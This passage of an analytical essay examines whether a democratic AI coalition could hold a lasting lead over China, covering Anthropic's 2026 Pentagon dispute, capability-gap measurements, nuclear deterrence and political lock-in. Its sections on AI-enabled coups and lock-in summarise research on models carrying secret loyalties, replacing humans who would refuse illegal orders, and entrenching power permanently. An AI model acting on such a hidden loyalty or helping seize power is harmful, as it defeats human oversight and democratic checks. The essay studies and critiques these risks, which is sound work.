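The document is harshest about Europe. It warns that the continent faces "civilizational erasure", mainly through immigration, accuses its governments of suppressing free speech and opposition, and proposes cultivating resistance within European countries to Europe's present course. Its supporters would call this a defence of democracy, since the document objects to restrictions on speech and to the exclusion of nationalist parties. Most European governments saw it as a plan to help their domestic opponents.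 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, replied that allies do not threaten to interfere in each other's politics. The Kremlin's spokesman said that the new strategy largely matched Russia's own view.

Relations got worse in January 2026, when Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Several European countries sent small numbers of troops there, and he threatened eight of them with new tariffs. On 21 January he ruled out force and, after talks with NATO's secretary general, withdrew the tariff threat. Denmark's military intelligence service had warned in December 2025 that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies.

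On 20 January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world was in "a rupture, not a transition", and urged middle-sized powers to act together so that the great powers could not coerce them one by one. Four days earlier he had agreed to let a limited number of Chinese electric cars into Canada at a low tariff, in return for Chinese concessions on Canadian farm exports. Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff if Canada made a full trade deal with China.

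None of these countries left the American alliance. NATO members had promised in 2025 to raise their defence and related spending to 5 per cent of output, so American pressure also produced some of what Washington wanted. But Ikenberry argued that allies accepted American leadership because the United States limited its own power, and in January 2026 those allies had reason to doubt that it would. A coalition that has to agree on chip exports and hold together for decades needs more trust than these allies had. Another president may restore some of that trust, but allies and rivals will remember how quickly American policy can change.

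The administration has also departed from the part of the plan that Amodei considers most important, keeping advanced chips from China. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved customers there. Amodei wrote a few weeks later that selling China such chips was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

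### The limits Amodei proposes

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei lists four uses of AI that could create or entrench an autocracy: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, mass propaganda and strategic advice (a "virtual Bismarck"). He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those he fears might misuse them and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies that merely host large data centres. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those safeguards. He adds that some of them are already eroding in some democracies.

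His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would absolutely rule out two uses at home, mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He does not think existing American law is enough to prevent mass surveillance. For example, the constitution probably would not stop the government from recording conversations in public. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

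Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses in defending democracies, so he asks for caution and oversight of these uses instead of a ban. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help supervise such weapons directly. He also wants an international taboo against the worst abuses, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity.

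This improves considerably on the 2024 essay, in which Amodei mostly hoped that democracies would decide wisely. The general rule is still vague, because almost any weapon makes a democracy a little more like its adversaries. The two absolute limits are clearer, but Amodei proposed them when the Pentagon was already a customer of his company, and they soon led to a dispute.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

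In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions.

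Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut the company out of defence work, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. On 26 February Amodei said in a public statement that the company could not in good conscience accept. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but said that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them.

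Pentagon officials answered that they did not intend to spy on Americans en masse, which they said was already illegal, or to remove people from decisions to kill. They objected to a supplier having a say in military operations. This argument is serious because Anthropic, unlike a president, was not elected and cannot be voted out, and an army cannot easily fight with equipment whose maker may object halfway through.

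The word "lawful" is the weak point. As Amodei noted in his statement, American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine these records into profiles of almost everyone, and much of that might be legal. Anthropic's limit therefore ruled out uses that "any lawful use" would have permitted.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon could accept such terms from OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic was probably as much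 about who has the final say as about the limits.

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, and the company sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures while the case proceeded. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

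The episode gives mixed evidence on the fifth condition. A company openly refused a demand from the armed forces and a judge sided with it against the president, neither of which could happen in China. But the government also tried to severely damage the company's business for insisting on limits that officials said they had no wish to cross. Other companies will have noticed that risk. The limits also existed only in a contract, and the next supplier can agree to different terms.

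### How AI could remove a check on seizing power

The coup of August 1991 in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not carry it out. KGB commandos refused to storm the building where Yeltsin was holding out, and some tank crews went over to him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research organisation, argue that AI could remove this protection. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and ordinary people to keep working, but if AI can do those jobs, the person who controls it no longer needs their consent.

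The more people an illegal order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose that an order needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. If five people can do the same work with AI, the chance rises to 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent. Real soldiers watch one another, so their refusals are not independent, and a coup can survive some refusals, but an illegal order is still more likely to be carried out when it needs fewer people.

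Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways the danger could arise. A head of state or a general could insist on military AI that obeys him personally instead of the law. Someone involved in building a model could give it a secret loyalty, which would then spread to every agency and army unit that adopted the model. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone who might oppose them.

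For the first danger, they propose that companies and governments agree on rules under which AI refuses to help with a coup, and that military AI follow the law rather than any individual's commands. To guard against secret loyalties, they want outside experts to inspect models and their training, and security to be strong enough to stop insiders from tampering. To prevent exclusive access, they want developers to publish what their strongest systems can do, keep records of how insiders use them, and share them with several institutions that can check one another. They also advise armed forces not to depend on a single supplier.

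Much of this could work, and AI might even be a better safeguard than human soldiers, who have often obeyed illegal orders. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so if one reliably refuses such orders, a whole army of them may refuse too. But the same uniformity makes a hidden flaw far more dangerous, and nobody yet has a dependable way to find a secret loyalty in a large model. A president facing an emergency would also want systems that follow orders without objection.

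The safeguards also conflict with the entente strategy, which depends on speed and secrecy, while Davidson and his co-authors want several institutions to have access and time to inspect. A coalition could do both to some extent, for example by giving courts and legislative committees their own secure access. But this would slow it down, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to spare.

### The companies' own power

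Restrictions such as Anthropic's leave an important decision about government power with a private company. Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants to pace an industry while leading it applies here too, because nobody elected the people who write an AI company's terms of use. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help with something voters want, or give in when a contract is large enough.

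Amodei largely agrees. When a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said no one had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making such decisions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks AI companies fourth among those who might seize power, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. They run large data centres, know the models best and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Because they lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, an attempt to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious, but he does not rule it out.

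He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can cope, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware in private, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. He also wants the public to watch the companies' ties to government closely. Anthropic has a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board, but the public does not choose the trust's members.

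A company can abandon a promise of this kind whenever it changes its mind, and Amodei's stronger answer is to ask for legislation. Congress could ban AI-driven mass surveillance at home and require human control over autonomous weapons, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to decide these questions. Such a law would limit the president's power, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so for now it depends on the president's consent.

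## Whether a lead in AI would last longer than the lead of 1991

Laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons can take years to pass, and a coalition would have to pass them while it was still ahead. The American lead of 1991 lasted long enough for that, since China needed about twenty years to build weapons that could threaten American carriers near its coast. By most current measurements, the American lead in AI is four to nine months.

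The American lead of 1991 shrank because China's economy grew faster than America's and guided weapons spread. Even in the 1990s, nuclear weapons limited what the United States could do with its lead. The first condition of the entente strategy is that a lead in AI yields superiority. For that to hold, AI would have to turn into military power quickly and be effective against a nuclear-armed rival. The sixth condition is that the lead lasts. For that to hold, rivals would have to be unable to catch up, or the coalition would have to fix the political order in place before they did.

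### The measured gap

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far China trails America, it takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and works out how long ago the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never less than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

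By December 2025 no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April. But the scores have wide margins of error. The score for o3 could be anywhere from 144.5 to 148.8, and the score for an Alibaba model released in July could be from 141.9 to 148.4.

Most figures for 2026 compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. The proxy may become less accurate, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

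Epoch AI has used its index for this comparison too. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made its own estimate from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has compared a DeepSeek model with earlier American ones, The Decoder reports.

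| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI, 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, 2026 | Best open model (Chinese) and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
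| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |

In the British tests, the size of the lead depended on the task. On 70 short hacking problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months before it. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as an Anthropic model released almost seven months before it. AISI cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. Long tasks matter more for military purposes, so the gap of almost seven months is probably the more useful figure here.

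Other studies give the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, because a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on one set of tests and an Anthropic model 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Stanford University's yearly survey of AI had found a similar gap of 2.7 per cent in the spring (The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). But in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, but the larger cause is probably that the two indices use different tests, and easier tests produce closer scores.

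It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. CAISI found that it was widening, though The Decoder points out that independent measurements showed it roughly constant and that CAISI may have a political agenda. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and American companies have made it harder to train a model on the answers of a stronger one (*distillation*). The article bases its estimate partly on the Epoch figure on hacking, which it treats as a measure of general intelligence. Since 2023, the United States has stayed ahead by some months without pulling away.

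All these tests measure only models available to the testers, so they can miss models that developers keep back, as Anthropic did when it first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. They also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run far more copies. But the Chinese models are cheaper to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and a little over $1 with a DeepSeek model.

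### Chips, people and electricity

Anthropic thinks that tighter limits on China's access to chips, together with measures against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would be several times the present lead, but still short compared with the American lead of 1991. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that denying China chips can slow it by no more than a few years, because it will eventually build its own. He adds that selling chips to China would not make it dependent on them, since it is determined to develop its own industry anyway. The forces that eroded the lead of 1991 would therefore return within a few years, unless something happened first to make the lead permanent.

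China's other resources seem less likely to close the gap soon. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, examines several common reasons to think China is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. The Stanford survey, however, found that the movement of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent. Both findings can be true, because researchers already in the country may stay while fewer newcomers arrive, but the decline would eventually hurt a country that relies on immigrant researchers.

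Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she examined seemed to be based on the idea that a larger lead is always better. If no lead is enough, the coalition can never stop competing. Anthropic similarly warns that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, but an eternal 1991 needs something close to one.

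### The argument for a runaway lead

Amodei thinks a lead might last because of recursive self-improvement. The leading country would have the best AI to help design the next generation, and might pull further ahead. Anthropic adds that more chips give a laboratory the computing power to run more experiments and so find better methods, and that this advantage compounds as AI takes over more of the research.

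Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one four months behind the other. If the leader's capability after t months is C(t), the follower's is C(t − 4), and the leader is ahead by a ratio of C(t) / C(t − 4). The gap stays at four months, but the ratio depends on how capability grows.

- If capability grows by the same amount each month, the ratio shrinks towards one. A leader with 16 months of progress behind it is 16/12 = 1.33 times as capable as the follower, but after another four years it is only 64/60 = 1.07 times as capable.
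- If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable.
- If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, the leader pulls away. In symbols, dC/dt = kC², where k is a constant, and the solution is C = 1/(km), where m is the number of months left before growth becomes unbounded. The follower has m + 4 months left, so the ratio is (m + 4)/m.

The table follows all three cases for 11 months, starting with m = 12 in the last one.

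| Months from the start | Same amount each month | Doubling every four months | Growth rate rises with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1.17 | 2 | 5 |

In the last case, the gap widens almost entirely at the end. A year before growth would become unbounded, the leader is only a third more capable than the follower, and an observer could easily conclude that the lead did not matter. One month before that point, the leader is five times as capable.

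Eventually a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, would slow the leader down. The follower would keep going and reach the same limit four months later, which would bring the ratio back to one. A runaway lead of this kind is therefore very large but very brief. To make it last, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower.

The two developers need not follow the same path, however. A discovery is often easier to make second, because the follower can read published research and learn from the leader's products. Mozilla estimated that the capability of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and no later measurement shows that they are about to catch up, but the estimate at least shows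 that a follower can improve faster than a leader.

A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. If the leader doubled its capability every four months and a follower short of chips took five, the leader's advantage would double every 20 months. The coalition's lead could grow this way for as long as the shortage lasted, without any runaway process. This is the more believable route to a long lead, but it depends on chip controls that Amodei expects to work for only a few years.

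#### What the evidence of 2026 supports

The public measurements fit steady doubling best. Mozilla's estimate for closed models rests on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. A constant doubling time of 5.5 months corresponds to the second case in the table, in which a lead of a fixed number of months stays constant in relative terms.

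In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because recursive self-improvement has begun. AISI has also reported that two American models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

However, the doubling time might fall from six months to four and stay there, in which case the ratio between leader and follower would settle at a new level. The third case requires the doubling time to keep falling as capability rises. A few months of rapid progress cannot show this, and Amodei gives no series of measurements that does. He can see unpublished results inside his own company, so his opinion carries some weight, but he also has an interest in people believing that a lead in AI is decisive. For now, the evidence supports steady doubling, with a real possibility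 that something faster has begun.

If it has, the coalition would face a difficult choice, because the process that could give it a decisive lead is the one Amodei now wants to slow, even if that means losing part of the lead. In the doubling model, a developer that is four months ahead and pauses for six weeks goes from twice as capable as its rival to about 1.6 times as capable. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, but a lead of four to nine months is too short to allow that much time.

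### From better models to national power

Even a large lead in models is only the first step towards superiority. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied how new technologies changed the ranking of the great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He concluded that the country that gains most from a *general-purpose technology*, one that almost every industry can use, is the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, and this may not be the country that leads in inventing it.

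Ding's best-known case is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the day, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, and to a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt them. The process took decades. Japan later led in several branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where more industries made good use of computers.

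If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model matters far less than how many factories, hospitals and military units can use a fairly good one. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, through national programmes such as "AI Plus", than in building human-level AI. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to the Stanford survey, so it is adding more machines that AI could control.

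But China may not manage to spread the technology as it wants to. Ding himself found earlier that China was much better at producing new technology than at getting its ordinary companies to adopt it. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. Still, Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

Powerful AI could also break the pattern. The technologies Ding studied spread slowly because people had to learn new skills and rebuild factories around them. A system as able as the one Amodei describes could do much of the engineering and training itself. Anthropic argues that a state could field a new military capability in weeks rather than years. This is most plausible for software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could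 presumably have looked for the same flaws, so a few months' lead in hacking could matter a great deal. But the advantage might not last, because defenders can use a model to repair their systems before a rival has one as good. Even if AI designed them, ships, aircraft and ammunition would still take years to build.

#### Whether rivals could copy the weapons

The spread of precision strike suggests that rivals eventually copy successful weapons, but Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying them has become much harder. They compare Germany's imitation of the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's imitation of the American F-22 stealth fighter. *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship within about three years. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China had stolen a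 great deal of information about American fighters, but its own stealth fighter did not enter service until 2017, at first with engines of an older design.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. Building a battleship in 1906 took much the same skills as other heavy industry. A modern fighter depends on millions of lines of software and on materials and electronics that have to work together under extreme conditions. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is in the experience of engineers and companies, so a thief with the drawings still can't build the aircraft.

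If the coalition used AI to design even more complex weapons, rivals might need many years to match them, even after they had equally good models. The lead in weapons could then outlast the lead in AI. But a rival doesn't always need the same weapon. China answered American aircraft carriers mainly with missiles, which were easier to build.

AI might also remove the obstacle that Gilli and Gilli describe. China lacked engineering experience, which is one of the things powerful AI would supply. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who steals them and has the chips to run the model has a working copy. Distillation can reproduce part of the model's ability without theft. A coalition that used AI to make expert knowledge widely available at home would find it hard to keep that knowledge from other countries.

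### Nuclear deterrence

Better drones and hacking would not let the coalition dictate terms to China or Russia if those countries could still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country from an enemy with powerful AI. The enemy might use AI to locate and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. It might take over the country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment for a nuclear response. Or it might invade with drones and bet that the defender would not start a nuclear war over it. Amodei accepts that none of this may be feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on that, and he wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their arsenals more secure.

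He worries that an autocracy could conquer democracies. But the coalition would need the same breakthroughs to overcome Chinese or Russian deterrence, so his reasons for doubt are also reasons to think the first condition could hold in full.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani had argued the opposite in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons, cut off its leaders' ability to order their use, or shoot down whatever was launched. AI might help with each of these, but the defender could use AI too, and physical limits would remain. The oceans are very large and hide submarines well, mobile launchers keep moving, and a defender can add decoys more cheaply than an attacker can add interceptors.

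Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue mainly that no leader could be certain of neutralising a rival's nuclear arsenal. China has about 620 warheads. An attack that disabled or stopped 99 per cent of them would still let about six through, enough to kill millions of people. No leader could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so even if more capable AI improved the prediction of its outcome, a president would still have to trust that everything would work the first time.

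The argument is strong when applied to a sudden disarming attack, but weaker when applied to the slow takeover that Amodei describes, which wouldn't require destroying any warheads. But a slow takeover would probably work better against democracies, where foreigners can reach the public freely, than against China, whose government censors the internet and watches for foreign influence, so a coalition couldn't rely on it to make China accept its terms.

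Researchers at RAND have studied the same problem for longer. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn drew on workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear strategy, who disagreed about what AI could do by 2040. Geist and Lohn concluded that the effect on deterrence would depend at least as much on what each side believed about the other's AI as on what that AI could do. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argued that AI may also help states fool one another's sensors, which would make weapons harder to find.

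If beliefs matter this much, the coalition could face the dangers of threatening China's deterrent without gaining the benefits. A Chinese government that feared for its arsenal could build more warheads and also plan to use them sooner in a crisis. Amodei recognises a version of this problem in a footnote, which notes that differing assessments of deterrence could make nuclear conflict less stable.

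Even when deterrence holds, AI superiority could help the coalition defend Taiwan or Ukraine better, protect its own networks and deny rivals easy gains. But the coalition probably could not force a nuclear-armed government to give up competing permanently, and an eternal 1991 depends on that part of the first condition.

### Making an order permanent

If the coalition did gain enough power, it might not have to stay ahead of its rivals for ever, because it could use its advantage once to establish an order that nobody could later overturn. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets out how this might be possible. They use *lock-in* for a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

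Their argument starts from the reasons why political orders have ended in the past. Founders die, and their successors want different things. Officials and soldiers stop obeying. Foreign powers conquer the state or outgrow it. Advanced AI could deal with each of these:

- Computers can store a detailed account of an institution's goals, or the AI systems that hold those goals, and correct copying errors indefinitely. If the systems began to drift, the institution could check them against the originals.
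- AI systems that reliably shared those goals could replace officials, soldiers and police, the same change that could make coups easier.
- If one institution, or several that cooperated, already dominated the world, no outsider would be strong enough to overthrow it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim only that this is possible. It would require AI systems whose goals people could set precisely and verify, which nobody can yet do. It would also require a power that was already dominant, which makes the argument less useful for the entente strategy, because the coalition would need superiority over its nuclear-armed rivals before it could make that superiority last.

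The mechanism would also work for almost any goals. An autocrat could use it to preserve his own rule, and might find it easier than a democracy would to specify what he wanted. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died or when his forces refused to shoot. A regime with machines for police and instructions that outlived its ruler would avoid both dangers.

A government could read every message and identify every critic with AI that is good enough for the task, even if the coalition's AI is better. If a coalition model reached that standard, a model four to nine months behind would reach it soon afterwards. Amodei fears that the world could divide into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each in full control of its own people and unable to defeat the others. A coalition with a permanent lead might stop those blocs from expanding but be unable to free anyone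 inside them, so the fourth condition (democracy gains ground within countries) could fail even if the sixth held.

Amodei hopes that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. The comparison doesn't fit his own account very well. Feudal societies could not compete with industrial ones, whereas he argues that AI would make autocracies harder to overthrow. People may therefore be less able to reject autocracy, even with better reasons than ever to do so.

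Locking in democracy is difficult for a different reason, since much of its value is that voters can correct mistakes. Germany's 1949 constitution limits what is locked in. Its "eternity clause" forbids amendments that would abolish basic principles such as human dignity and democratic government, but elected parliaments can change almost everything else. A coalition might likewise try to make only elections and basic rights permanent. But German judges can reinterpret the clause, and the constitution allows the German people to replace the whole document. If AI systems enforced an order that nobody could reinterpret or replace, any error in how it defined elections and rights would be permanent too. An order modeled on the United States in 1800, then among the most democratic countries in the world, would have allowed slavery and kept almost all women from voting.
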